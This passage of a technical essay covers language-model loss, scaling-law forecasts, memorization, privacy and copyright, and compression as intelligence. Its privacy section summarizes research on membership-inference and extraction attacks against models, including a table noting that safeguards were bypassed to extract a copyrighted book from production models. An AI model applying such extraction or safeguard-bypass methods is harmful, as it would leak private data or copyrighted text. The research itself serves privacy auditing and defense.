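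The choice of held-out text also matters. Lourie and colleagues used questions about conversations to compare models trained on C4 and RedPajama, two collections of web text and other material. The models trained on RedPajama did better when compared at the same loss on C4, but worse when compared at the same loss on computer code. This is probably because RedPajama contains a lot of code, so models trained on it predict code better than their general ability would suggest. The result fits Mayilvahanan and colleagues' finding that the training data determines the curve, and it means that a single loss isn't enough to rank models trained on different data.

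Some exceptions remain even when the data is held fixed. *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* compared models that differed only in weight decay. The models in one set had a billion parameters each and were trained on 140 tokens per parameter, far more than is optimal for a fixed computing budget.

| Weight decay | Held-out loss (nats per token) | Reasoning after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
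| 0.1 (the usual value) | 2.609 | Worst of the three |
| 0.3 | 2.621 | Better |
| 1.0 | 2.706 | Better |

Lower loss still tended to go with better results overall, and no group had more than ten models. In another set of models, stronger weight decay also narrowed the gap between training and held-out loss, which suggests that those models had memorized less. Memorizing less may help a model learn new tasks, but the experiments don't separate this from other effects of weight decay.

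These results don't contradict those of Mayilvahanan and colleagues, who tested their models without fine-tuning them. Loss may be a good guide to what a model can do now but a worse guide to how much it will gain from further training.

### Counting some tokens more than others

Average loss gives every token the same weight, but a test may depend on only a few of them. In a worked solution to a mathematics problem, most tokens are ordinary wording and only a handful are part of the calculation, so a model can lower its average loss by predicting the wording better without getting better at mathematics.

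Ge, Xing and colleagues (2025) showed in *Capability Salience Vector* that public models with the same average loss can score quite differently on tests of knowledge and reasoning. They then trained a small scoring layer to weight each token so that the weighted loss would predict benchmark scores. They fitted the weights mostly on smaller models and used them to predict the scores of larger ones, with up to 72 billion parameters. The table converts their mean squared errors into typical errors in percentage points.

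| Benchmark | Average loss | Loss on correct answers | Weighted loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge (MMLU) | 15 | 18 | 4 |
| Reasoning (BBH) | 24 | 29 | 5 |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 27 | 31 | 8 |
| Everyday situations (HellaSwag) | 6 | 18 | 7 |

Weighting helped a great deal on three of these benchmarks and slightly hurt on HellaSwag. The loss on correct answers did worst on all four, although Mayilvahanan and colleagues had found it regular. Unlike the models in their study, these came from several developers and had different training data. The weights may not work for an unrelated task, because the 550 texts used to fit them came from the benchmarks themselves.

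*Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (Patel, Reddy and colleagues, 2026) measures how well a model predicts an expert solution, written by a person or a stronger model, without requiring the model to solve the problem itself. At each token, the researchers record statistics such as whether the expert's token was among the model's top five guesses. Combining ten statistics with eight ways of weighting the tokens gives 80 possible measures.

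They tested the method on 18 reasoning models from six families, using six hard benchmarks in science, mathematics, programming and professional knowledge. They chose a combination of measures on four benchmarks and used it to rank the models on the other two. The rank correlation with the models' actual scores averaged 0.81, where 1 is a perfect ranking, compared with 0.36 for loss on ordinary web text. The best single measure reached 0.54, so most of the improvement came from combining several.

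The measures also helped with forecasts during training. Using checkpoints from the first 80,000 steps of a 7-billion-parameter model, Patel and colleagues predicted its accuracy on ten simpler benchmarks after 1.4 million steps. The typical error was 2.4 percentage points with their method and 5.9 with loss. Loss gave better predictions on three of the ten benchmarks. On one of these, a set of easy science questions, its error was 0.1 points, compared with 4.9 for their method. The test covered a single training run, and the best measure varied from task to task.

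Both methods find tokens that predict a score, but predicting those tokens may not require a rule. If the expert solutions leaked into a model's training data, the model could predict them from memory and look more capable than it is.

### Abilities gained after pretraining

Developers usually train a model further after pretraining, the long phase in which it learns to predict text. In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own answers, and training makes those that receive a high reward more likely. The reward might depend on whether a mathematical answer is correct or a program passes its tests. The loss recorded at the end of pretraining can't reflect anything the model gains this way.

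Ge and colleagues' benchmark results show that training a model to follow instructions can raise or lower its scores. The original 7-billion-parameter Qwen2 model scored 73.8% on school mathematics, and the version trained to follow instructions scored 87.3%. Yi-6B's score on the reasoning benchmark fell from 44.8% to 31.0% after such training. The two versions in each pair share the same pretraining, so the final pretraining loss can't explain the difference. Further training of this kind often combines fine-tuning on examples with reinforcement learning, and these scores don't separate their effects.

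Measuring loss on web text after the further training doesn't help much either. The 18 models that Patel and colleagues ranked had gone through six kinds of further training, which may be one reason web-text loss ranked them so poorly. Measures taken from expert solutions did better. Across later checkpoints of a model being trained to reason, their rank correlation with accuracy averaged 0.84, and they could be extrapolated to almost twice the amount of training used to fit them. Gains made after pretraining may therefore be predictable from measures other than pretraining loss, but so far the evidence comes from one model.

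This limits what forecasters can conclude from scaling laws alone. *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson, 2025) uses a scaling law to argue that cheap models will catch up with expensive ones. It compares a developer with a fixed $1,000 budget to one whose spending grows about 3.6-fold each year. Both benefit from better chips and algorithms. By its formula, the gap in loss peaks after a little over three years and then shrinks, because each further increase in compute reduces loss by less.

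Gundlach and colleagues are unsure whether the argument holds under reinforcement learning. It depends on all models approaching the same fixed target, the distribution of human text. A model that learns from rewards can acquire skills that this text doesn't contain, so two models with almost the same loss on the text could differ greatly in what they can do.

### The Direct Approach

The most ambitious forecast from loss is the Direct Approach, developed at the research group Epoch AI. Epoch AI's *Direct Approach Interactive Model* uses it to estimate when transformative AI will arrive, meaning AI whose wide use would change the world as much as the industrial revolution did. The argument has five steps:

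1. A model that can write scientific papers indistinguishable from real ones can do work that would transform the economy.
2. The closer a model's loss is to E, the more text a judge needs to tell its writing from a human's.
3. Human judges need more text than an ideal judge who knows all the probabilities, by a multiple called the slowdown factor.
4. A scaling law gives the compute needed to bring the loss close enough to E.
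5. Trends in spending, chips and algorithms show when that much compute will be available.

Liu uses a model's excess loss, L − E, to estimate how much text an ideal judge would need to tell human writing from the model's. If E equals the entropy of human text, then L − E is the KL divergence between the human and the model, and each token of human text moves the judge's log odds toward the right answer by L − E nats on average. Reaching odds of 10 to 1 from even odds takes ln 10, or about 2.3 nats, so the judge needs about 2.3/(L − E) tokens. Liu puts GPT-4's excess loss at 0.14 nats, which gives about 16 tokens.

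Epoch estimates that an average scientific paper has about 5,600 tokens. The table shows how close to E a model must get for a paper of that length to pass, using three slowdown factors from Epoch's range and the compute formula that Liu uses.

| Slowdown factor | Largest excess loss allowed (nats per token) | Compute needed (operations) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.004 | about 10^35 |
| 53 | 0.022 | about 3 × 10^30 |
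| 290 | 0.12 | about 5 × 10^25 |

GPT-4's training took roughly 2 × 10^25 operations. The requirement is about twice that or several billion times as much, depending on the slowdown factor. Epoch took its range for the factor from a poll of its own staff and calls this input perhaps the most subjective of all. Liu estimated a factor of 5 to 14, which implies the largest requirements, from an online game in which people chatted for two minutes and then guessed whether their partner was human. That estimate is rough too, because the game used several AI models and Liu had a loss estimate for only one.

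The second step is also weak because it treats E as the entropy of human text. If the true entropy is 0.1 nats per token lower, even a model with unlimited compute would have an excess loss of 0.1, and a judge with a slowdown factor of 53 would detect the model after about 1,200 tokens. No amount of scaling would then let the model write a whole paper without being detected. Epoch also acknowledges that its scaling law comes from models trained on internet text rather than scientific papers.

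The first step is open to doubt in both directions. A paper can read like a real one and still report experiments that nobody ran. An AI system could also do useful research without imitating human writing, so Epoch treats the result as a loose upper limit on the compute needed and shifts its estimates downward.

*XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs* reports that the forecast's original settings in May 2023 gave a median date of 2036 and a 70% chance by 2050. The version now on Epoch's site, last revised in early 2024, gives a median of 2029, a 57% chance by 2030 and an 85% chance by 2050. The listed revisions include faster growth in spending and lower compute requirements, but no new measurements of how loss relates to ability. Epoch presents the output as an extrapolation of trends, not as its overall view.

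Some forecasters whose estimates went into the model gave much lower probabilities when asked directly about transformative AI. With inputs from superforecasters, people with strong records in forecasting tournaments, the model produced a 53% chance of transformative AI by 2070, while the superforecasters' direct estimate was 3.75%. For experts, the model produced 65%, and their direct estimate was 16%.

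The median date, 2029, is still about three years away. In November 2026, Epoch AI tested six models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, on real tasks from its own work. None met its standard for an employee, but that doesn't refute the forecast. Even if transformative AI did arrive in 2029, that wouldn't confirm the reasoning about loss, because developers now also train their models with reinforcement learning, which the calculation leaves out.

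## What does the split tell us about leakage of private data?

Measures of memorization give totals and averages, but a privacy leak usually concerns one person's data. A model with 8 billion parameters can hold 28.8 billion bits, and a 128-bit key takes up one part in 225 million of that. Even if we could measure what the model memorized to within 1%, the margin of error would leave room for more than two million keys.

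Privacy researchers therefore test individual examples. They use membership inference to find out whether the model trained on an example, and extraction to get the model to output it. Membership can be sensitive in itself. If a clinic trains a model on its patients' records, anyone who can show that a person's record was in the training data learns that the person was a patient. Extraction would reveal what the record contains.

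### Predicting when a membership test fails

The simplest membership test uses the model's loss on the example, since an unusually low loss suggests that the model has trained on it. Morris and colleagues measured how well this works as the training set outgrows the model's capacity. They used the F1 score, which combines the share of flagged passages that really were in the training data with the share of training passages that the test flags. Guessing scores about 0.5 and a perfect test scores 1. Their fitted formula is

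F1 = ½ · (1 + 1.34 · σ(−0.034 · (r − 33.14)))

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) and r is the size of the dataset relative to the model's capacity, in the units used for the fit. When the dataset is small, the formula gives a score close to 1. As the dataset grows, the score falls to 0.5. (The June 2025 preprint prints the ratio upside down, which would make huge datasets the easiest to test. The constants and the results below fit only dataset size over capacity.)

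Morris and colleagues fitted the formula to small models, then used it to choose dataset sizes that should give particular scores in two larger models.

| Predicted score | Observed with 124 million parameters | Observed with 1.5 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 0.53 | 0.55 |
| 0.75 | 0.66 | 0.71 |
| 0.95 | 0.98 | 0.96 |

The predictions were close at both ends of the range and too high in the middle, by 9 points for the smaller model and 4 for the larger.

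The larger model's score was already down to 0.55 at about 7 training tokens per parameter. The formula gives 0.50 at 20 tokens per parameter, and a model with 8 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens has nearly 1,900, so this test should be useless on that model for a typical passage. But the formula describes only one simple test and averages over passages.

### Stronger membership tests

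A low loss can also mean that a passage is easy to predict. Stronger tests correct for this by comparing the model's loss on the passage with the losses of reference models, at least some of which were not trained on it. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, trained more than 4,000 models of 10 million to 1 billion parameters to run such a test. They reported the test's AUC, which is the probability that it scores a random training example above a random unseen one (0.5 for guessing).

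With 20 training tokens per parameter and a single pass over the data, the AUC ranged from 0.547 to 0.699, although the formula for the simple test predicts no detectable signal at this ratio. A failed loss test therefore doesn't show that a model has kept no trace of an example. The traces were weak, and the model with a billion parameters had an AUC of only 0.553. Repetition strengthened them, with the AUC rising from 0.620 to 0.744 when a 44-million-parameter model trained twice on half the data instead of once on all of it.

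Hayes and colleagues also checked whether the most detectable examples could be extracted. Of the 1,000 examples with the highest scores in one model, 713 were in its training data. The most exposed of these would have taken about 230,000 attempts to extract with 90% confidence. A model can therefore show signs of having trained on a text without being likely to reproduce it.

Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026), in *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, measured the trace that a single exposure to a document leaves in a model. They repeated the last 50 billion tokens of training for OLMo 2 1B, an open model with a billion parameters, using the same data in the same order except for some inserted documents. To choose these, they paired documents by source, length and difficulty, then picked one from each pair at random. They used the original model, which had not trained on any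 of the inserted documents, as the reference.

In 4,832 pairs of documents that were new to the model, one exposure lowered the loss by an average of 0.0221 nats per token, after subtracting the change for the other document in the pair. Over 4,000 tokens, that adds up to about 128 bits, as many as in one of the random keys. A model that stored a key would reproduce it exactly, but here the 128 bits are spread across all 4,000 tokens, so each token becomes only about 2% more likely.

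The AUC was 0.767, but at a threshold that wrongly flagged 1% of unseen documents, the test caught only 3.8% of the inserted ones. If 0.2% of the tested documents had been in the training data, more than 99% of the flagged documents would be false positives. One reason the test is unreliable is that training on some documents also changes the loss on similar ones. Training lowered the model's loss on unseen physics and mathematics papers from arXiv, a preprint server, by 0.0421 nats per token. Training on a particular paper lowered the loss on that paper by only a further 0.0232 nats.

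The test worked better on short, formulaic text. With a separate threshold for each kind of document, it caught 52% of posts from the question-and-answer site StackExchange, compared with 5.5% of full arXiv papers.

Training on a whole collection is much easier to detect than training on one document, because the random variation averages out. With the exact reference model, a statistical test needed 13 matched pairs to have an 80% chance of detecting that the model had trained on one document from each pair. An outsider wouldn't have that reference model, but the test needed only 14 pairs with a model trained on the same data in another order. It needed 87 with the publicly released model from before this stage of training. Without any reference model, no method had an AUC above 0.566 on single documents.

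All of these results come from pretraining, when a model is trained on an enormous amount of text. *Powerful Training-Free Membership Inference Against Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) reports that studies have consistently found fine-tuned models to be much more vulnerable. That matters for privacy because a company or hospital is more likely to fine-tune an existing model on its own records than to pretrain one.

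### When does reproducing text show memorization?

A model may produce a passage from its training data because it stored the passage or because the passage was predictable. When Morris and colleagues trained models on web text without duplicates, they could extract a smaller share of the training passages as the dataset grew. On the largest datasets, the models reproduced training passages word for word about as often as they correctly completed unseen ones, so training on a passage did not make them noticeably more likely to reproduce it.

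A reproduced string is therefore weak evidence of memorization unless the same test rarely succeeds on comparable unseen text. The finding is also an average over web text, so it may understate the risk for the data people most want to protect. Morris and colleagues found that models still memorized some passages containing rare tokens, and Hayes and colleagues found that passages with unusual words were more vulnerable to membership inference. Names, account numbers and addresses are unusual in the same way.

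Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, tested 14 models on 200 books. They gave each model 50 tokens from a book and calculated the probability that it would produce the next 50 exactly. They counted a passage as extractable if this probability was at least 0.1%. At that threshold, the model needs only about 10 bits to encode the 50 tokens. An ordinary passage of this length, at 3 bits per token, takes 150 bits, and the chance of producing it exactly is about one in 10^45.

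The researchers also ran the test on books published after the models' training, to check that the threshold wasn't picking up lucky guesses. Nothing came close to passing except copyright notices and popular quotations, which appear in many places.

Meta's Llama 3.1 70B had memorized about 0.6% of the passages in a random sample from Books3, a collection of nearly 200,000 books in its training data, but nearly all of George Orwell's *1984* and the first Harry Potter book. Prompted with only the opening words of the Harry Potter book, it generated a nearly exact copy of all 304 pages. For *Sandman Slim*, a novel whose author was suing Meta, less than 0.4% of the text was extractable. Most of the 200 books tested were closer to *Sandman Slim* than to Harry Potter in how much text could be extracted.

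The share of a book that can be extracted from a model depends on the test. For Toni Morrison's *Beloved*, it rose from about 12.5% to nearly 80% when the prompts were 800 tokens long instead of 50. A model may therefore have stored a text even if one method fails to extract it.

Companies that offer models as a service add safeguards against this. Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting books from production language models*, tested four such models in August and September 2025. The table gives the share of the first Harry Potter book that they recovered almost word for word from each.

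| Model | Share of the book recovered | Did they have to bypass safeguards? |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.8% | Yes |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% | No |
| Grok 3 | 70.3% | No |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.0% | Yes |

The figures can't be used to rank the models, because the settings differed and each row is a single run. Harry Potter was also an extreme case. Ahmed and colleagues tried to extract eleven books still in copyright, and most attempts recovered no more than 10% of the text. Still, the results show that an entire book can be open to extraction even when the average rate of memorization is low and the model has safeguards.

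### Repeated text

Famous books are a special case partly because their text appears in many places. *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (Carlini et al., 2023) found that models reproduce more of their training data when they are larger, when an example appears more often, and when the prompt is longer. Banaei and colleagues measured how repetition affects membership inference by inserting some arXiv papers into the training data several times.

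| Times the model saw the paper | Fall in loss (nats per token) | Papers caught, at 1% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.023 | 6% |
| 2 | 0.040 | 14% |
| 4 | 0.080 | 41% |
| 8 | 0.159 | 79% |

The effect grew almost exactly in proportion to the number of copies, up to the maximum of 32. The percentages are rough because there were only about 100 pairs for each number of copies.

The division into structure and noise is most misleading as a guide to privacy when private data is repeated across pages. A random key on 50 pages counts as structure and a key on one page counts as noise, but a model is more likely to store and reproduce the repeated key. A model with a low estimate of memorized noise could therefore still leak sensitive data that appears on many pages. Removing duplicate pages helps, but it doesn't remove a phone number that appears on 50 otherwise different pages.

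The effect of a training document also fades. In the experiment on OLMo 2, documents inserted near the start of training had lost at least 79% of their peak measured effect by the end. Documents inserted near the end kept most of their effect, but it was smaller to begin with because training updates were smaller by then. Further training to follow instructions and solve problems removed little of what remained. Averages for a finished model therefore don't show differences in when and how often each text appeared in training.

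### Limiting the influence of each example

Differential privacy puts an exact limit on each example's influence. For two datasets that differ only in one example, and for any set S of possible outcomes, it requires

P(outcome in S, with the example) ≤ e^ε · P(outcome in S, without it) + δ

A smaller ε means stronger protection, and δ is a small allowance for cases where the limit set by ε fails. To provide this protection, the training program caps each example's contribution to every update and adds enough random noise to hide it.

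Google trained VaultGemma, an open model with a billion parameters, this way from the start. *VaultGemma* (2025) reports a guarantee of ε ≤ 2 and δ ≤ 1.1 × 10^(−10) for each sequence of 1,024 tokens. Suppose one of these sequences contains a random 128-bit key. A model that never saw the sequence would output the key with probability 2^(−128) per attempt. Training on the sequence can multiply this probability by at most e² (about 7.4) and add at most δ, for a total of at most about one in nine billion. This limit holds for every key and every method of extraction, and it would hardly change if somebody made a billion attempts.

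A short description of the model limits only the total number of keys stored, so it can't guarantee that any particular key wasn't stored. Differential privacy limits how much each example can contribute but hardly limits the total. An ε of 2 allows each sequence to contribute up to roughly 2.9 bits. VaultGemma's 13 trillion tokens make about 12.7 billion sequences, which could together contribute about 37 billion bits. That is about ten times what a model of its size could hold at 3.6 bits per parameter.

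The guarantee is weaker for membership inference than for long keys. Under it, a test that wrongly flags 1% of unseen sequences could still catch up to 7.4% of the sequences used in training. The test on OLMo 2, which had no such guarantee, caught only 3.8% of documents seen once. That figure isn't directly comparable because it is an average for one test, while 7.4% is a limit for the most exposed sequence and the best possible test.

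Repetition weakens the protection too. VaultGemma's guarantee counts each copy of a repeated sequence as a separate example, and its developers sampled some documents up to seven times. By the standard rule for groups of examples, the probability that the model outputs a key found in seven sequences could be as high as about one in 50,000. With 13 copies, the limit exceeds 1, so it guarantees nothing. These are worst cases, and actual leakage may be far lower. The developers tested about a million passages from the training data and detected no memorization, though they did detect it in every earlier Gemma model they tested.

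### What privacy costs

Ordinary scaling laws predict that more compute keeps lowering the loss. *Scaling Laws for Differentially Private Language Models* (2025) found that in private training, with a fixed amount of data and a fixed ε, compute beyond a certain amount brings little or no improvement. With a data budget of 10^8 and an ε of 1, the best loss required about 10^20 operations and a model of only 114 million parameters. Beyond that point, a developer who wants a lower loss needs more data or has to accept weaker privacy.

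VaultGemma's developers predicted its loss to within 1% but published its benchmark scores instead of the loss. The table compares those scores with the scores of Gemma 3 1B, a model of the same size trained without differential privacy, and the largest version of GPT-2, released in 2019.

| Benchmark | VaultGemma 1B | Gemma 3 1B | GPT-2 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy science questions (ARC-E) | 51.8 | 71.3 | 51.1 |
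| Everyday situations (HellaSwag) | 39.1 | 61.0 | 47.9 |
| Trivia (TriviaQA) | 11.2 | 39.8 | 6.0 |

The developers conclude that private training produces models about as useful as ordinary ones from roughly five years earlier. The gap is especially wide on trivia, as one would expect if private training mainly prevents a model from learning rare facts. The two models, each with a billion parameters, differ in other ways, including training data, so differential privacy may not account for the whole gap.

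Private training can also make a model less accurate without raising its loss. In *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a 6-billion-parameter model on Wikipedia articles and then had it write articles on the same subjects. On science topics, the privately trained version often had a lower loss than the ordinary one, but a smaller share of its statements was correct. On recent AI topics, which the original model couldn't have known about, 32.9% of statements were correct before fine-tuning, 37.7% after ordinary fine-tuning, 33.8% after private fine-tuning with ε = 16, and 31.6% with ε = 8.

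When the private models had failed to learn something, they spread their probabilities over more possible next tokens and made up incorrect details rather than simply leaving it out. Ramesh and colleagues also found that a fact had to recur several times before a privately trained model learned it, and that with stricter privacy the model didn't learn it even at the highest frequencies they tried. This is the practical side of Feldman's argument that accurate learners have to memorize rare examples. A training program that must not depend on any single page can't learn a date of birth from one page, whether the date belongs to a private person or a little-known composer.

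### Is a model a compressed copy?

The claim that a model is a compressed copy of its training data has also been made in court. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, a US case brought by book authors, the plaintiffs argued at a May 2025 hearing that training resembles lossy compression, which shrinks a file by discarding some of its detail. On this view, a model merely repeats what it trained on, so training doesn't transform the books into anything new. This matters because copying is more likely to count as fair use under US law if it is transformative.

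In *The Fallacy of Compression*, the legal scholar Matthew Sag objects that the claim is accurate in the technical sense of compression but misleading to anyone who thinks of music files. He points out that an MP3 encoder discards the same kinds of detail from every song, and what remains can stand in for the original. A language model keeps a few works almost whole and very little of most others, and nobody can reliably predict which ones it will keep. Showing that it has memorized one book therefore doesn't show that it has memorized the rest.

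The two-part code supports this objection. Recovering a text from a language model used as a compressor takes both the model and the data part, and developers distribute only the model. For an ordinary passage at 3 bits per token, someone with only the model would need about 150 more bits to recover 50 tokens. For a passage the model has memorized, the data part shrinks to almost nothing, so the model works as a copy. "Compressed copy" therefore describes Llama 3.1 70B fairly for *1984* but poorly for *Sandman Slim*.

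Courts have reached different conclusions. According to Ahmed and colleagues, US courts held in the first two decisions that training can be fair use, with limitations, and noted that the plaintiffs had not shown that the models could reproduce substantial parts of their books. When the music-rights society GEMA sued OpenAI, a German court found that memorized works inside a model can themselves be infringing copies. That ruling was under appeal in January 2026.

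Cooper and colleagues argue that some models may legally be derivative works of some of the books they have memorized. In the United States, damages can reach $150,000 per work, and courts can order the destruction of infringing copies, which might include the model. But they think these claims are poorly suited to class actions, in which the plaintiffs must share issues and injuries, because memorization varies so much between books, even books by the same author. In a footnote in *VaultGemma*, Google's developers reject the premise that a model "contains" its training data in the sense of holding a copy. They describe the model as memorizing attributes from which it can sometimes generate that data.

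In a July 2024 discussion paper, Hamburg's data-protection commissioner argued that language models don't store personal data. The European Data Protection Board was more cautious in its Opinion 28/2024 that December. It said that a model trained on personal data counts as anonymous only if the likelihood of extracting that data, or of obtaining it through ordinary queries, is insignificant. We can't tell whether a particular model meets this standard from an average number of memorized bits, because the standard depends on what people can get out of that model.

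## Is better compression the same as greater intelligence?

In a copyright case, calling a model a compressed copy of its training data is an accusation. In AI research it has often been closer to praise, because some researchers hold that compressing data well and being intelligent are the same thing. Their argument has four premises:

1. A good predictor is a good compressor, and a good compressor is a good predictor.
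2. The shortest code for rich data, such as the text of the internet, has to contain the regularities in that data.
3. Training brings neural networks close to such codes.
4. A system that holds those regularities has what it needs for general intelligence.

### Three versions of the argument

The computer scientist Marcus Hutter launched the Hutter Prize in 2006. It rewards people who compress a file of Wikipedia text further than anyone has before, with the program that unpacks the file counted as part of the compressed size. *ARC-AGI Without Pretraining* (2025) says the prize is based on the idea that the ability to compress is equivalent to intelligence.

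The theory behind the prize starts from Solomonoff's ideal predictor, which combines all possible predictors and gives more weight to those with shorter programs:

S(x) = Σ 2^(−ℓ(q)) · q(x)

Here q(x) is the probability that predictor q gives the data x, and ℓ(q) is the length of q's program in bits. The sum is at least as large as any one of its terms, so the mixture's total loss exceeds that of any predictor q by at most ℓ(q) bits. If a 1,000-bit program predicts the data well, the mixture's total loss is at most 1,000 bits higher, however long the data is. No program can compute this mixture, but Delétang and colleagues, including Hutter, use it to argue that optimal compression and optimal prediction are equivalent.

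In 2007, Shane Legg and Hutter proposed a definition of intelligence that Huang and colleagues report as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. The definition doesn't mention compression. Legg and Hutter's formula scores an agent by adding up the rewards it would earn in every computable environment, with more weight on simpler environments, as measured by Kolmogorov complexity. Prediction is only part of intelligence even in this theory, because Hutter's ideal agent, AIXI, uses Solomonoff's predictor to predict the results of its actions and then searches for the actions with the highest expected reward.

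Finzi and colleagues quote a 2019 example that Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, used to make the case for language models. A murder mystery reveals the criminal's name near the end, and a model that can predict the name must have inferred from the evidence who committed the crime. *Why We Care About Understanding* (2026) credits Sutskever with the broader observation that training a network to predict the next word drives it to compress its data. According to *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025), the researcher Jack Rae went further in a 2023 talk, "Compression for AGI", arguing that the ability to compress is the same thing as intelligence, not merely correlated with it.

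### Are predictors and compressors interchangeable?

Arithmetic coding turns any predictor into a compressor. Delétang and colleagues did the reverse by measuring how much each possible next symbol would lengthen a compressed file. A symbol that adds 3 bits gets a probability of 2^(−3), or one in eight. The method works poorly in practice. When they used gzip this way to complete half-finished images, the results were much noisier than those from Chinchilla 70B.

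Mazor, Morgan and Pass (2026) prove in *Language Modeling is Monotone Compression* that predictors are equivalent to monotone compressors. In a monotone compressor, if one text comes before another alphabetically, its code comes first too. Arithmetic coding has this property, but many other compressors don't. Converting a predictor into a monotone compressor adds at most 2 bits to the average length of a whole message, and converting back adds nothing.

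The conversion back relies on the compressor preserving order. Suppose we want the probability that a text beginning "th" continues with "e". If we feed random bit strings to the decompressor, the strings that produce texts beginning "the" all fall in one unbroken range. A program can find both ends of that range quickly by repeated halving, and its width gives the probability.

Without the order, the equivalence can fail badly. Suppose files each list 1,000 pseudorandom 128-bit keys and end with the 256-bit seed that generated them. A compressor can read the last line and store only the seed, since the seed is enough to regenerate the keys. A language model reads from the beginning, so it has to predict all 128,000 bits of keys before it reaches the seed. Mazor and colleagues prove that if one-way functions exist, there is data that a fast compressor can compress perfectly but on which every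 fast predictor has an excess loss proportional to the length of the data. If no such functions exist, any fast compressor can be turned into a predictor that is almost as good.

This barely weakens the argument about language models, because a language model is a predictor. It does mean that a program could compress files very well without being able to predict text from left to right.

### Should the compressor's own size count?

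Compression can be measured by the size of the compressed data alone, or by the combined size of the compressed data and the model. Delétang and colleagues measured both, and the ranking of the compressors reverses between the two. The table gives compressed size as a percentage of the original for a gigabyte of Wikipedia and a gigabyte of image patches.

| Compressor | Wikipedia, data only | Wikipedia, including the model | Images, data only |
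|---|---|---|---|
| gzip | 32.3 | 32.3 | 70.7 |
| Small transformer (3.2 million parameters) | 17.0 | 17.7 | 215.8 |
| Chinchilla 1B | 11.3 | 211.3 | 62.2 |
| Chinchilla 7B | 10.2 | 1,410.2 | 54.7 |
| Chinchilla 70B | 8.3 | 14,008.3 | 48.0 |

(The abstract of the same paper gives 43.4% instead of 48.0% for the largest model on images.)

When the model's size is counted, the small transformer easily compresses the Wikipedia file best. But it had trained on the first tenth of that file, and when Delétang and colleagues gave it images, its output was more than twice as long as the input. Nobody would call it the most intelligent program in the table. Leaving out the model's size favors memorization instead, since a program that contained a copy of the file would compress it to almost nothing.

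Which model compresses best also depends on how much data there is. At two bytes per parameter, Chinchilla 70B takes up 126 gigabytes more than Chinchilla 7B, but its compressed text is smaller by 1.9% of the original text's size. It would have to compress about 6.6 terabytes of similar text to make up for its larger size. If both models could be encoded in about 1 bit per parameter, as Qiu and colleagues found for much smaller models, 0.4 terabytes would be enough.

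Rae proposed measuring compression by the area under the training loss curve, which is the length of the prequential code. A large network's size then adds nothing to the code length, and the code is shorter if the network learns faster. This measure fits the argument much better than the Hutter Prize's rule does, although most of the code length is still the entropy of the text.

### How much of the code is structure?

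Finzi and colleagues estimated how the information in three kinds of data divides into structure and noise. They used 5 billion tokens each of web text, chess games and small greyscale images, and trained networks of up to 160 million parameters. (One caption gives 1 billion tokens, but the main text and the experiment's description both give 5 billion.) Structure was a tiny fraction of the total in all three. Web text had the most structure, followed by chess. The images had the most information overall but the least structure. More than 99% of their information counted as noise, such as the exact brightness of each pixel.

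They also used published scaling laws to extrapolate to a trillion tokens and far more compute. Language again had the most structure. Images had much more structure when a program first converted them into tokens that stand for larger visual features, so the ranking depends partly on how the data is represented.

Their formula also gives a rough figure for text. For an unlimited model, the estimated structure per token is b/(1 − b) times the scaling law's penalty for finite data, where b is the exponent of that penalty. In Besiroglu and colleagues' refit of the Chinchilla curve, b is about 0.37 and the penalty at 1.4 trillion tokens is about 0.08 nats. The estimated structure is then roughly 0.05 nats per token, or between 2% and 3% of the total loss of about 1.9. The true share is probably lower, because the formula relies on the heuristic subtraction, which usually gives estimates several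 times too long.

Loss is still useful for comparing models when the share of structure is small. On the same text, the noise is the same for every model, so differences in held-out loss come from what the models have learned. But the number of bits a piece of knowledge saves is a poor measure of how much intelligence it took to acquire. If a murder mystery has ten equally likely suspects, naming the right one saves 3.3 bits. A novel of 100,000 tokens takes about 300,000 bits at 3 bits per token, so naming the murderer shortens the code by about a thousandth of one percent. A model that became slightly better at placing commas could easily save more. A model could also name the murderer without reasoning from the clues if its training data included a review that revealed the ending.

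Still, Sutskever's example shows that predicting a text can require an inference its author never made, since the author may have chosen the murderer first and invented the clues afterwards. Finzi and colleagues tested this idea with sequences of eight symbols. A table of random probabilities determined which symbol was likely to follow which, and the networks saw the table with some parts missing. They reached a loss that is possible only by using the visible parts of the table and also estimating the missing parts from the sequence so far. The program that produced the data never does this estimating, so training for prediction alone can teach a network a method of inference that nobody put into the data.

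Nobody can check how close trained networks come to the shortest codes. Requential coding describes these networks in far fewer bits than their parameter counts suggest, but the transformers that failed to predict rule 30 missed a rule that takes only eight bits to state. Networks find regularities that their architecture and training make easy to learn, including many useful ones.

### Worse compression and better transfer in chess

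Finzi and colleagues found a case where a model with a higher loss on the same information seemed to have learned more, which shouldn't happen if better compression is the same as greater intelligence. They trained transformers on records of online chess games, formatted either with the moves before the final board position or with the position before the moves.

A game record contains the same information whether the moves or the final position comes first, but the two formats are not equally easy to predict. Given the moves, a model can work out the final position by updating the board after each one. Given the final position, it has to infer what kind of game could have led there. With enough computing power, the networks that saw the board first had a higher loss and more measured structure. With little computing power, the difference disappeared, probably because the networks learned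 only surface statistics that both formats share.

The researchers then fine-tuned a 10-million-parameter model of each kind on 50,000 examples of two new tasks. The two models did about equally well on chess puzzles, where the model must find the best next moves. The model trained with the board first was significantly more accurate at position evaluation, where the model sorts positions into nine classes from clearly lost to clearly won.

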